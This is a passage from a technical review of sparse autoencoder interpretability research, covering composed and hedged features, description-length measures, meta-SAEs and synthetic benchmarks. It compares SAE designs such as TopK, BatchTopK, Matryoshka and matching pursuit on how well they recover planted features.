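Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested whether SAEs learn such combinations. Their data had two pairs of features, which can be thought of as two shapes and two colours, and each input contained one feature from each pair. A small network compressed the four features into two dimensions, with the shapes in opposite directions along one axis and the colours in opposite directions along the other. The researchers then trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on these two-dimensional activations, using five learning rates and five penalty coefficients.

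The shape and colour on an input always had the same strength in the first dataset and had independent strengths in the second. On both, the SAEs mostly learned composed features, which stand for pairs such as "red circle", whatever the setting. On the first, few settings produced latents close to the diagonals between the two axes, although the loss is lowest there. On the second, the latents of nearly all SAEs lay along the diagonals. A few runs on the second dataset with a high learning rate and a weak penalty found single features, but other runs at the same settings learned composed features and had a lower loss.

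A commenter objected that every input in the first dataset lies exactly on a diagonal, so the pairs are the natural features of that data. Anders agreed that the post had misidentified the dataset's true features. The commenter made the same objection to the second dataset, arguing that the diagonals are its principal directions, and Anders accepted that too. But both datasets have the same variance in every direction, so neither has unique principal directions.

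The L1 penalty explains the result better. If the strengths are $a$ and $b$, latents along the planted axes have activations that add up to $a + b$, and latents along the diagonals have activations that add up to

$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2} + \frac{|a-b|}{\sqrt2} = \sqrt2\,\max(a,b).$$

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, so the comparison depends only on sparsity. The averages below assume that strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The last row is for a third dataset, in which 75% of inputs contained a single feature.

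| Data | L1, planted | L1, diagonal | L0, planted | L0, diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 | 2 | 1 |
| Independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 | 2 | 2 |
| Independent, 75% single features | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 2 |

The diagonal dictionary is the sparser description when the strengths are equal, as the commenter said. When they are independent, the two dictionaries tie on a sparsity–reconstruction plot, but the L1 penalty is 6% lower for the diagonals. The data still contain evidence for the planted axes, because the points fill a square whose sides are parallel to them, but neither L0 nor reconstruction error reflects that evidence.

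When 75% of inputs had a single feature, more of the best SAEs found the planted features, but many still did not. Neither the learning rate nor the penalty had a consistent effect. The planted dictionary is better on both measures of sparsity here, so the problem was that training failed to reach the better solution, not that the objective favored a worse one.

Allowing for the criticism, the experiments still show that the L1 penalty slightly favours the diagonals in the second dataset and that training failed in the first and third. Using only two sets of two features also makes composites unusually favourable. Ten shapes and ten colours would give 100 pairs, each a tenth as common as a single feature, and Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to find the true features in large models of this kind.

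They also tried a remedy Till had proposed, a penalty on the cosine similarity between decoder directions. It did not help, because the four diagonals are at the same angles to one another as the four planted directions. When they penalised absolute similarity, some latents collapsed onto each other. A commenter on Till's post reported an early trial on a one-layer language model, in which a similar penalty lowered the reconstruction score only from 0.846 to 0.828 at almost the same L0. That result does not show that the latents were closer to the true features.

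### One latent between a parent and its child

The pair latents above reconstruct some inputs exactly. A hedged latent in an SAE that is too narrow may reconstruct none. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues showed this with a single latent and two perpendicular features of strength 1, a parent $f_1$ and a child $f_2$ that fires only with the parent. Let the parent appear alone with probability $p_{10}$ and with the child with probability $p_{11}$. The latent has tied weights and no bias, so its expected error is the one from the proof of Theorem F.1. Written with the angle $\theta$ from the parent towards the child, it is

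$$p_{10}\sin^2\theta + p_{11}(1-\sin 2\theta).$$

At $\theta = 0$, where the latent matches the parent, the slope is $-2p_{11}$, so tilting towards the child lowers the error. At 45 degrees, where the latent matches the sum of parent and child, the slope is $+p_{10}$, so the latent has gone too far. The minimum lies between the two, at the angle where

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2p_{11}}{p_{10}} .$$

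Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for two sets of probabilities and found a single minimum between parent and sum in each. The formula gives these values:

| Parent alone | Parent and child | Error at parent | Error at sum | Lowest error | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.070 | 17° |
| 10% | 30% | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 40° |

The latent fires on 40% of inputs wherever it points within this range, so L0 is the same throughout. In the first row, the hedged latent has a 30% lower error than the correct one at matched L0. In another experiment, a one-latent SAE was trained on data in which the parent appeared on 25% of inputs and the child on a fifth of those. The formula predicts a child component 0.24 times as large as the parent's, and the trained latent's was about a quarter as large.

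An L1 penalty can't remove this kind of hedging, because the child never appears alone, so the tilt never makes the latent fire on extra inputs. If the child sometimes appears without the parent, the tilted latent fires weakly on those inputs, and a strong penalty on this extra firing can prevent hedging. In the experiment with a positive correlation, hedging remained at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 and disappeared at 0.1.

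When two features are negatively correlated, the latent for one learns a negative component of the other. Feature 2 appeared on 10% of inputs with feature 1 and on 20% of inputs without it. The decoder bias adds about 0.2 of feature 2 to every reconstruction, which is too much when feature 1 is present, so the latent for feature 1 subtracts about 0.1. When feature 2 appears alone, the negative component moves the latent's pre-activation further below zero and the ReLU still outputs zero, while if both features appear, the latent activates slightly less. Neither effect raises the L1 penalty, so a larger L1 coefficient doesn't push the SAE to remove the negative component. The component has the same sign as the correlation, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found when too few latents were active.

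With a second latent, the SAE learned both features exactly, whether the correlation was positive or negative, even at a coefficient of 0.001. The hedging in these experiments therefore came from having too few latents, not from the correlation alone.

### Features that never occur apart

Extra latents don't help if two features always occur together in the same proportion. If $c_2 = r c_1$ on every input, then

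$$c_1 f_1 + c_2 f_2 = c_1 (f_1 + r f_2),$$

and an experimenter who had planted the single feature $f_1 + r f_2$ would have produced exactly the same activations. No reconstruction objective can separate the two features, and neither can any other method that sees only the activations.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, acknowledge this limit but argue that it is a special case. In their example, someone sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word is enough until the person has to describe a tree on its own, and then they need a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk part of the first. Using "tree" and "sidewalk" instead would also take two words, but would give shorter descriptions.

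They prove a general version. Suppose each activation is a sum of at most $K$ of $M$ features, and every combination of $K$ features occurs with freely varying strengths. Then no other dictionary can describe every activation with fewer than $K$ active latents, and any dictionary with fewer than $M$ latents needs at least $2K$ active latents on some input.

However, the theorem doesn't cover Till's dictionary. For $K \geq 2$, its conditions exclude any dictionary that contains $f_1$, $f_2$ and their sum, because the three are linearly dependent. An SAE's training loss doesn't exclude such dictionaries. The theorem also concerns the maximum number of latents that any input needs, whereas L0 is an average. A latent for a common pair lowers the average even if the maximum stays the same.

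### Counting bits instead of active latents

L0 alone can't be the right measure of a good description. As a commenter on Till's post pointed out, an SAE with unlimited width could have a separate latent for every input, which would give perfect reconstruction and an L0 of 1 while revealing nothing about the structure of the data. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose to count bits instead. They treat the SAE as a code and ask how many bits it takes to send an input's latent activations to someone who already has the decoder. For a dictionary of $D$ latents with $B$ bits of precision per activation, the number is at most about

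$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D),$$

so a wider dictionary has to pay for itself by lowering L0. For an SAE on the language model GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and seven bits of precision, this gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 neurons directly would take 5,376. For one latent per possible 128-token text, they give 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied where their formula adds, and the formula gives about 2,006. The SAE still has the shortest code, although it is the only one of the three that loses information.

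Their toy model has two features, A and B, that are either present or absent. One SAE has one latent for each feature. The other has three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together, like the first three combinations in Till's argument. Both SAEs reconstruct perfectly, and the one with three latents always has the lower L0. The table gives the number of bits needed to communicate which latents fire if each feature appears on 10% of inputs.

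| Both present | Correlation | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 2% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 9% | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

Minimizing L0 selects the composite latent even when the features are uncorrelated. Minimizing description length selects it only when their correlation is above about 0.16, which seems closer to how people coin words for combinations.

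The bit count depends on the code, though. The two SAEs carry the same information, and a code that used the joint probabilities of all the latents would need the same number of bits for both. Ayonrinde and colleagues code each latent separately because they want a reader to be able to understand each one on its own. For nested features, they allow a code that sends the child only when the parent is present. With the firing rates of the four-feature absorption model, a parent on 25% of inputs and a child on 5%, the planted pair takes 1.10 bits under separate coding and 0.99 under the nested code. The absorbing pair takes 1.01 bits, which is fewer than the planted pair needs under separate coding but more than it needs under the nested code.

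They also trained SAEs of different widths on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. The sparsest SAE had latents that resembled whole digits from the training set. The SAE with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that several digits share. Judged on sparsity and reconstruction alone, the SAE with near-copies of whole digits would have ranked first.

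### Latents that can be taken apart

In a trained language model, a researcher can still check whether a latent breaks up into simpler ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) did this on GPT-2 Small in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made up of indivisible parts. In their illustration, objects have one of three shapes and one of three colours. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each shape and one for each colour, so each object activates two. A larger SAE might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so each object activates only one.

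They looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, of which about four were active for each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. When they gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

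The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, leaving 45% unexplained. Its latents may also be composites, since a meta-SAE has the same objective as an ordinary SAE. The experiment therefore shows that many SAE latents have interpretable components, but not that those components are the model's basic units.

Leask and colleagues also moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of these latents improved the reconstruction because the smaller SAE had no similar latents, so it was incomplete. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single width gives a canonical set of latents and that researchers should choose the width to suit the task.

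Peng and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion from SAEs on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 latents. One latent, for words starting with "a", got worse as the SAE grew and then recovered at the largest widths. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones, so some feature splitting may come from too low an L0. But stability across widths is weaker evidence of indivisible features than it seems, because a latent for two features that always occur together would also be stable.

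Making latents harder to decompose worsens reconstruction. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) trained an SAE and a meta-SAE together on GPT-2 Large and penalised the SAE for directions that the meta-SAE could easily reconstruct. Compared with an ordinary SAE at the same L0 of 64, the average correlation between the firing of two latents fell by 7.5% and the squared error rose by 9.3%. The penalised SAE had separate latents for "too" meaning "excessively" and "too" meaning "also", while the ordinary SAE merged them. The average score on a test of how well written descriptions predict when latents fire rose from 0.230 to 0.248, but only 51.6% of matched latents scored higher. Levinson concedes that an Einstein latent may be a good use of a place in the dictionary.

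### When a low recovery score marks an error

We can't tell from a recovery score alone whether a latent is wrong or follows a different labelling of the features. If two features of equal strength always occur together, a latent along their sum has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with each, but the activations give no basis for separating the two. The hedged latent at 17 degrees has a higher similarity, 0.96 with the parent, but it is wrong under both labellings, because every non-empty input in that model is either the parent or the sum of parent and child, and the latent lies along neither.

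An experimenter can separate the two cases by adding common combinations to the list of planted features and scoring the SAE again. The hedged latent stays at 0.96. The MCC of Till's dictionary rises from 0.67 to 1.00, because its third latent now matches the pair. Feature 3 still has no latent, but MCC does not reflect this because it averages over only as many latent-feature matches as there are latents. The experimenter therefore also has to check each planted feature for a match, since a missing feature is an error whether or not combinations count as features.

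Comparing the training losses of the planted and composite dictionaries also helps. If the planted dictionary has the lower loss, as in the data with 75% single features, the SAE missed it because training failed to minimize the loss. If the composite dictionary has the lower loss and the features sometimes occur apart, whether the result counts as a failure depends on what the latents are for. In the example with nine coloured shapes, if the combinations are equally common, each "square" latent fires on only a third of the squares, which gives an F1 of 0.5. That score is poor for someone who wants to detect squares, but it doesn't matter to someone who wants a compact description of each object.

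For interpreting a network, the directions that count as true features are those the rest of the network uses. Till's definition required a true feature to play a causal role in the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise warns that a latent with a clear meaning may help reconstruction without being a causally meaningful unit. Most synthetic data come straight from a generator, so there are no later layers to check. The model of Anders and colleagues, however, has an output layer that reads each shape and colour separately, along the planted directions. By this standard, the planted features were the true ones even in the first dataset, although the activations alone were better evidence for the diagonals.

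## Experiments with thousands of planted features

Most of the small experiments used no more than 50 planted features and an SAE with one latent for each. An SAE on a language model probably has far fewer latents than the model has features, and those features overlap, co-occur and form hierarchies all at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to combine these conditions in one synthetic dataset.

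### A benchmark with 16,384 features

SynthSAEBench plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. On average, a feature's absolute cosine similarity with its nearest neighbour is about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model. Firing probabilities range from 0.4 for the most common feature to 0.0005 for the rarest, and the average strength of a feature when it fires is between 4 and 5.

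About two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. Each tree has a root and three further levels, and every parent has four children. Siblings never fire together, and a child fires more strongly when its parent fires strongly. Weak random correlations link features beyond the trees. An input contains 34 features on average.

The SAEs have 4,096 latents, so at least three-quarters of the features can't have a latent of their own at any L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs on 200 million samples each, at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds per value. The designs were a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka (whose latents form nested groups that must each reconstruct the input) and matching pursuit. For the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, a controller adjusted the sparsity penalty during training until the SAE reached the intended L0.

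They describe the benchmark as a lower bound on difficulty. Every planted feature is a direction, as SAEs assume, so an SAE design that fails on the benchmark is unlikely to succeed on a language model.

### How matching pursuit chooses latents

A matching pursuit SAE has no separate encoder and picks its latents one after another. It starts with the whole input as the unexplained remainder, $r_0 = x$, and at each step $t$ picks the latent whose decoder direction $w_i$ fits the remainder best:

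$$l_t = \arg\max_i\, w_i \cdot r_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - (w_{l_t} \cdot r_t)\, w_{l_t}.$$

After $k$ steps, the reconstruction is everything it has subtracted, and the error is the length of the last remainder squared.

Suppose two latents point along the planted features $f_1 = (1, 0)$ and $f_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the input is $2f_1 + f_2 = (2.6, 0.8)$. The input's dot products with the two directions are 2.6 and 2.2, so the SAE picks latent 1 and subtracts $(2.6, 0)$, which leaves $(0, 0.8)$. The dot product of this remainder with $f_2$ is 0.64, and subtracting $0.64f_2$ leaves a squared error of 0.23.

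An ordinary encoder that used the same two directions would compute both values, 2.6 and 2.2, from the original input. It would count the features' shared part twice, giving a squared error of 2.66. A trained encoder can learn to correct for one such overlap, but not for every combination of thousands of overlapping features. Matching pursuit avoids much of the double counting because it subtracts each chosen feature's contribution from the input before choosing the next.

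### The best reconstruction and the best recovery

On SynthSAEBench, matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but recovered the true features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, though they explained comparatively little variance. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs performed almost the same as each other. For most designs, the variation between seeds was too small to see in the plots.

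This reversal is better supported than most in small experiments, because a measure of directions and a measure of firing both show it. It also doesn't depend on L0 being too low, since the tested range extends well above 34. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report no score for an SAE built by hand from 4,096 of the planted directions. The result therefore shows that matching pursuit reconstructs better than SAEs with better features, but not whether it also reconstructs better than the best correct dictionary of that size.

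Even the Matryoshka SAEs were mediocre detectors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic regression probe for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, using labels that recorded when the feature fired, and the probes reached an average F1 of 0.974. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the probes had labels to set their thresholds and the SAE latents may match a slightly different set of features. But an ordinary SAE latent, like a probe, fires when a weighted sum passes a threshold, so an SAE encoder could do about as well as the probes on these features. The shortfall must therefore come mainly from the training objective.

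Matryoshka SAEs probably did better partly because of the data, since Matryoshka training counteracts absorption and the benchmark has thousands of parent-child pairs in which absorption can happen. The ranking stayed the same when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the trees deeper, but they don't report a version without trees. At low L0, many latents of the Matryoshka SAEs almost never fired and recovery dropped. A modified auxiliary loss, which trains these latents on the error of their own nested group, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

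### More overlap, better reconstruction

To find out why matching pursuit reconstructs so well, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. They trained every SAE at an L0 of 25. The features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. By their formula for random directions, the average similarity between nearest neighbours is about 0.1 in 1,536 dimensions and about 0.25 in 256.

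More overlap between features lowered the explained variance of every design except matching pursuit, whose explained variance rose while its MCC and F1 fell. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that matching pursuit fits the accidental overlaps between features instead of learning the features. They suggest this may be why more powerful encoders have rarely beaten the simple encoder in practice.

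A rough calculation supports this reading. Among 4,096 random directions, the one that best fits an unrelated vector accounts for about 1% of the vector's squared length in 1,536 dimensions, 2% in 768 and more than 5% in 256. A matching pursuit SAE can make such gains 25 times per input, each time by fitting what its earlier choices left unexplained. An ordinary encoder gains less because it chooses all its latents at once, and overlaps between them distort their sum. Fewer dimensions therefore make wrong directions more useful to matching pursuit, while making features harder to tell apart for every design.

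Other variations of the benchmark had smaller effects. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations between features, explained variance rose for every design except Matryoshka, and F1 fell slightly. They attributed the Matryoshka exception to idle latents. MCC showed no clear trend. Explained variance should rise and F1 should fall if the SAEs mix correlated features, as they did in the 50-feature model. The effect was much weaker here, perhaps because overlap and hierarchy already cause most of the loss in recovery. Changing how many independent patterns the correlations followed made almost no difference.

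### SAEs with the right width and the right L0

The SAEs in SynthSAEBench are too narrow by design, which could explain their poor recovery. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ruled out this explanation by training SAEs with 3,200 latents on data with 3,200 planted features. The features were random directions in 100 dimensions. On average, 20 were active at a time, matching the SAEs' L0 of 20. They fired independently, with strengths close to 1. All features fired equally often in one dataset, while in the other their firing probabilities ranged from about three in a million to 6%.

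When the planted features fired at equal rates, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, while the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. When the rates were uneven, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

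The equal-rate result would be a reversal only if TopK reconstructed worse than the other three. Korznikov and colleagues state the 67% for the three designs that failed and give no figure for TopK or for the planted dictionary, so both have to be estimated. Suppose an SAE keeps the $k$ latents that best fit the input and scales their combined output as well as possible. If its directions are random and $S$ is the sum of their squared cosine similarities with the input, it explains a share of roughly

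$$\frac{S}{1+S}.$$

With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the best 20 have an average squared similarity of about 0.08. That makes $S \approx 1.6$ and the explained variance a little over 0.6. The three failed SAEs had an explained variance of 0.67, only slightly better than random directions.

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) trained a TopK SAE on 12,288 planted features in 768 dimensions, with 60 active at a time. The SAE found almost none of the features. Its explained variance was 0.40, the same value the formula gives for random directions in that setting.

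In the experiment of Korznikov and colleagues, the planted directions would do better than random ones, though not perfectly. Interference on each reading is about half as large as a typical feature, and some 3,180 absent features can produce false alarms. If an encoder kept the 20 largest readings along the planted directions, only about seven would belong to features that were present. Its explained variance would still be roughly 0.8, by a similar estimate. TopK's better directions therefore very probably came with a better reconstruction score. This makes the equal-rate result a shortfall for the other three designs, and a sparsity–reconstruction plot that included TopK would have ranked the designs correctly.

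When features occurred at uneven rates, TopK tied on explained variance with SAEs that recovered far fewer features. This is striking because the most frequent 43% of features account for almost 99% of all feature occurrences, and the most frequent 8% for only about 55%. TopK apparently had the right directions for nearly everything that occurred, while the other SAEs had them for about half. Korznikov and colleagues report no spread over random seeds for this experiment, but a fivefold difference in recovery is unlikely to be noise.

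### The same benchmark with a different winner

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench and measured recovery by the average best cosine similarity. If the SAEs again had 3,200 latents, the average must be over latents, since 3,200 latents couldn't match most of the 16,384 features.

| Design | Explained variance, L0 20 | Similarity, L0 20 | Explained variance, L0 100 | Similarity, L0 100 |
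|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

At an L0 of 20, the designs rank in the same order on both scores. At an L0 of 100, the only difference is that BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which are nearly equal on both scores, swap places. The table therefore shows no sizable reversal. Matryoshka comes last in recovery, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found it the best of their five designs on the same data.

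The two studies disagree partly because they tested different designs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't train plain TopK SAEs, and Korznikov and colleagues didn't train matching pursuit SAEs, which showed the clearest reversal. But both studies included Matryoshka and BatchTopK and ranked them in opposite order, so differences in training must also have mattered. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned their training procedures to the benchmark and gave Matryoshka its own auxiliary loss, while Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their own synthetic data. A ranking of designs by recovery can therefore depend on how carefully each one was trained.

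### Why BatchTopK might fail where TopK succeeds

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict sparsity limit on every input, which leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. In a later appendix, they call the advantage an artefact of the simplified setup, because TopK brought no benefit on a real language model. But TopK also led in their own SynthSAEBench results, which counts against that explanation.

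Recovery is still possible under a limit that applies only on average. BatchTopK learned all the features in the 50-feature model. In the easiest setting of Choi and colleagues, with 3,072 equally frequent features, both TopK and BatchTopK reached an MCC of 0.98. The settings differ in how crowded the space is. The last row, calculated from the published settings, compares the typical strength of a feature with the interference from all the others.

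| | SynthSAEBench | Korznikov and colleagues | Choi and colleagues, easiest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted features | 16,384 | 3,200 | 3,072 |
| Dimensions | 768 | 100 | 768 |
| Active per input | 34 | 20 | 60 |
| SAE latents | 4,096 | 3,200 | 3,072 |
| Strength ÷ interference | 4.5 | 2.2 | 3.5 |

A possible cause is that BatchTopK compares readings across inputs. Before an SAE has learned anything, its readings are nearly all interference, which is larger for longer input vectors. A single threshold for the whole batch would then assign most of the latents to the longest inputs. With random directions and the settings of Korznikov and colleagues, an input one standard deviation longer than average would get about 36 latents, and one equally far below average would get about 4. The numbers of features in such inputs differ far less. The imbalance is much milder in the setting of Choi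 and colleagues, at about 84 and 40 latents. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also apply thresholds across inputs, and they failed too. TopK ranks latents within each input and always selects 20.

This explanation is a guess. Inputs in SynthSAEBench vary in length even more, yet Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found BatchTopK to be among the better designs there. Perhaps the features in that benchmark stand out enough from the interference that training finds the frequent ones anyway. Rescaling the inputs of Korznikov and colleagues to equal length and retraining BatchTopK could test whether variation in length is the cause.

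### Encoders that search for a better code

Matching pursuit uses more computation per input than an ordinary encoder but recovers the features of SynthSAEBench less well. Theory gives reason to expect it to do better. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that reads back every combination of active features needs a number of dimensions nearly quadratic in the number of active features, while an optimiser that searches for a sparse code can do so with a number linear in it, up to a logarithmic factor.

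*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves a related limit for SAE encoders. If there are more features than dimensions and at least two can be active at once, a weighted sum followed by a ReLU can't recover every sparse code exactly. For an input with only feature $i$ active, exact recovery requires the pre-activation of latent $i$ to equal the feature's strength and all the others to be zero or negative. If an input with only feature $j$ active is added, the pre-activations add too. Latent $i$ must still give the strength of feature $i$, so feature $j$ must contribute exactly zero to it. Because this holds for every pair of features, the encoder would need as many independent pre-activations as there are features, which is impossible when the activation vector has fewer dimensions.

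The theorem's standard is exact recovery of every possible code, so it doesn't establish how much an encoder loses on typical inputs. The supervised probes on SynthSAEBench have the same linear form as the encoder, and their F1 of 0.974 suggests the unavoidable loss there is small.

In their main experiments, O'Neill and colleagues planted 16 features in eight dimensions, with exactly three active per input, and compared SAEs with sparse coding, which searches for the best code for each input. Sparse coding's codes correlated more than 10% better with the true feature strengths, and its dictionary matched the planted one about 10% better. It also had slightly lower reconstruction error at each L0, so better reconstruction went with better recovery in these experiments. A third method, an encoder with an additional hidden layer, improved the dictionary match as much as sparse coding did but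 predicted the strengths barely better than the SAE.

Some of this gain may come from negative feature strengths, which a ReLU latent can't output. O'Neill and colleagues drew the strengths from a normal distribution, so half of them are negative. An SAE latent that reproduced every positive strength perfectly and gave zero otherwise would have a correlation of only about 0.73 with its feature. Their version of sparse coding can use negative values. The training set was also small, at 1,024 samples. In a variant where some features were much more frequent than others, sparse coding still did better, but by a smaller margin.

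### Scoring directions and strengths separately

Choi and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison in October 2026 with thousands of features and no negative strengths. Their data have 768 dimensions, as in SynthSAEBench, but the features fire independently and every SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features. They varied the number of features from 3,072 to 12,288 and used an exponent $\beta$ to vary how uneven the firing rates are, where 0 means equal rates. They scored the dictionary by the MCC of decoder directions, but they use the name MCC only for their second score, the correlation between a latent's activations and its feature's strengths. In the table, which covers 3,072 features, this second score is labeled strength correlation.

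| Rates | SAE | L0 | Explained variance | MCC (directions) | Strength correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | ReLU with L1 | 67 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| | TopK | 60 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| | Matching pursuit | 58 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | ReLU with L1 | 113 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| | TopK | 90 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| | Matching pursuit | 59 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| $\beta = 0.7$ | ReLU with L1 | 120 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
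| | TopK | 90 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| | Matching pursuit | 60 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

With equal rates, matching pursuit has the best reconstruction and the best recovery on both scores. At $\beta = 0.5$, it explains the most variance with the fewest active latents, but its directions match the planted ones slightly less well than those of the other two. Its activations still follow the true strengths best, so there is a small reversal on the direction score but not on the activation score. At $\beta = 0.7$, matching pursuit fails on every measure, and the failure is obvious from reconstruction alone. Choi and colleagues' formula for the rates would then make the two most frequent features present on every input, which may be too dense for a method that picks latents greedily.

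The equal-rate rows also include dictionaries that are equally good but have different reconstruction scores. The ReLU and TopK SAEs both have an MCC of 0.98, but their explained variance differs by 0.15. Choi and colleagues traced such differences to the encoder by keeping each trained dictionary fixed and searching for a better code for every input. For the ReLU SAE, explained variance rose from 0.66 to 0.89 and strength correlation from 0.83 to 0.98. For the TopK SAE, explained variance rose from 0.81 to 0.92 and strength correlation from 0.86 to 0.95. Much of the distance between the two SAEs on a sparsity–reconstruction plot therefore came from their encoders rather than the features they had learned.

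A better code hardly helped when the dictionary was bad. The TopK SAE with 9,216 latents had an MCC of 0.23. Searching for better codes raised its explained variance from 0.40 to 0.43 but left its strength correlation at 0.05.

Choi and colleagues then used the search throughout training. Their method finds a sparse code for each input with an L1 penalty, refits the sizes of the chosen activations without the penalty, and discourages latents that fire together from pointing in similar directions. With 3,072 features, it explained all the variance and matched every feature both when the features had equal rates and when $\beta = 0.5$. At $\beta = 0.7$, its MCC was still 0.97. They report near-perfect recovery in all 16 settings.

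So a more expressive encoder doesn't in itself lead to wrong features. In the experiments where it helped, the SAE had a latent for every feature. Once such an SAE has the right dictionary, a good search can reconstruct the input almost perfectly, so other directions can barely improve the reconstruction. In SynthSAEBench, at least 12,288 features have no latent, so part of the input always remains unexplained, and an encoder that searches can use any direction that happens to fit it. Correlation and hierarchy, both absent from the data of Choi and colleagues, give wrong directions more ways to improve reconstruction. If this explanation is right, their method should also lose some of its advantage on SynthSAEBench with 4,096 latents. They haven't run that test, and they didn't use narrow SAEs in their synthetic experiments.

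In their data, the success of Matryoshka SAEs did not extend to features with equal firing rates and no hierarchy. The Matryoshka SAE had an MCC of 0.82 in this setting, compared with 0.98 for BatchTopK at a similar L0, and it explained less variance.

### Why the best L0 depends on the recovery score

Changing L0 can affect F1 even if the latents' directions, and therefore MCC, stay the same. On SynthSAEBench, a higher L0 raised the latents' recall and lowered their precision. Earlier work on language-model SAEs found the same trade-off.

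An example with numbers close to the benchmark's shows how large the effect can be. In it, a latent points exactly along its feature, which is present on 1% of inputs with a strength of 4.5. Interference from the other features adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of about 1. The latent fires when the total exceeds a threshold, and lowering the threshold of every latent raises L0.

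| Threshold | Share of inputs on which it fires | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2% | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.1% | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.7% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 1 |

F1 is highest when the latent fires about as often as its feature occurs. The direction is perfect in all three rows, so MCC doesn't distinguish them. In real training, L0 also changes which directions the SAE learns, and the L0 that gives the best directions may not be the one at which latents fire at the right rate. In the SynthSAEBench runs of Korznikov and colleagues, all four designs had better directions at an L0 of 100 than at 20, although an average input contains only 34 features. Latents that fire as often as they do at an L0 of 100 would probably be poor detectors, so a researcher choosing between the two by F1 might well pick 20.

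MCC and F1 can also move in opposite directions when the data changes. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the spread of feature strengths from 0.5 to 10, MCC improved for every design and F1 fell. They explain that very strong firings make a feature's direction easier to find, while weak firings become hard to distinguish from interference. The simple ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty had the best MCC of all at the largest spreads, and they don't know why.

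Part of the fall in F1 may come from how the benchmark counts firings. The generator sets negative strengths to zero, so if strengths have a mean of 4.5 and a spread of 10 before this step, about a third of firings would have zero strength. Under the paper's definition, the feature still counts as present on those inputs, although it adds nothing to the activation. Even if all the remaining firings are detectable, a perfect latent would then have a recall of about two-thirds and an F1 of about 0.8.

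## Evidence from trained networks

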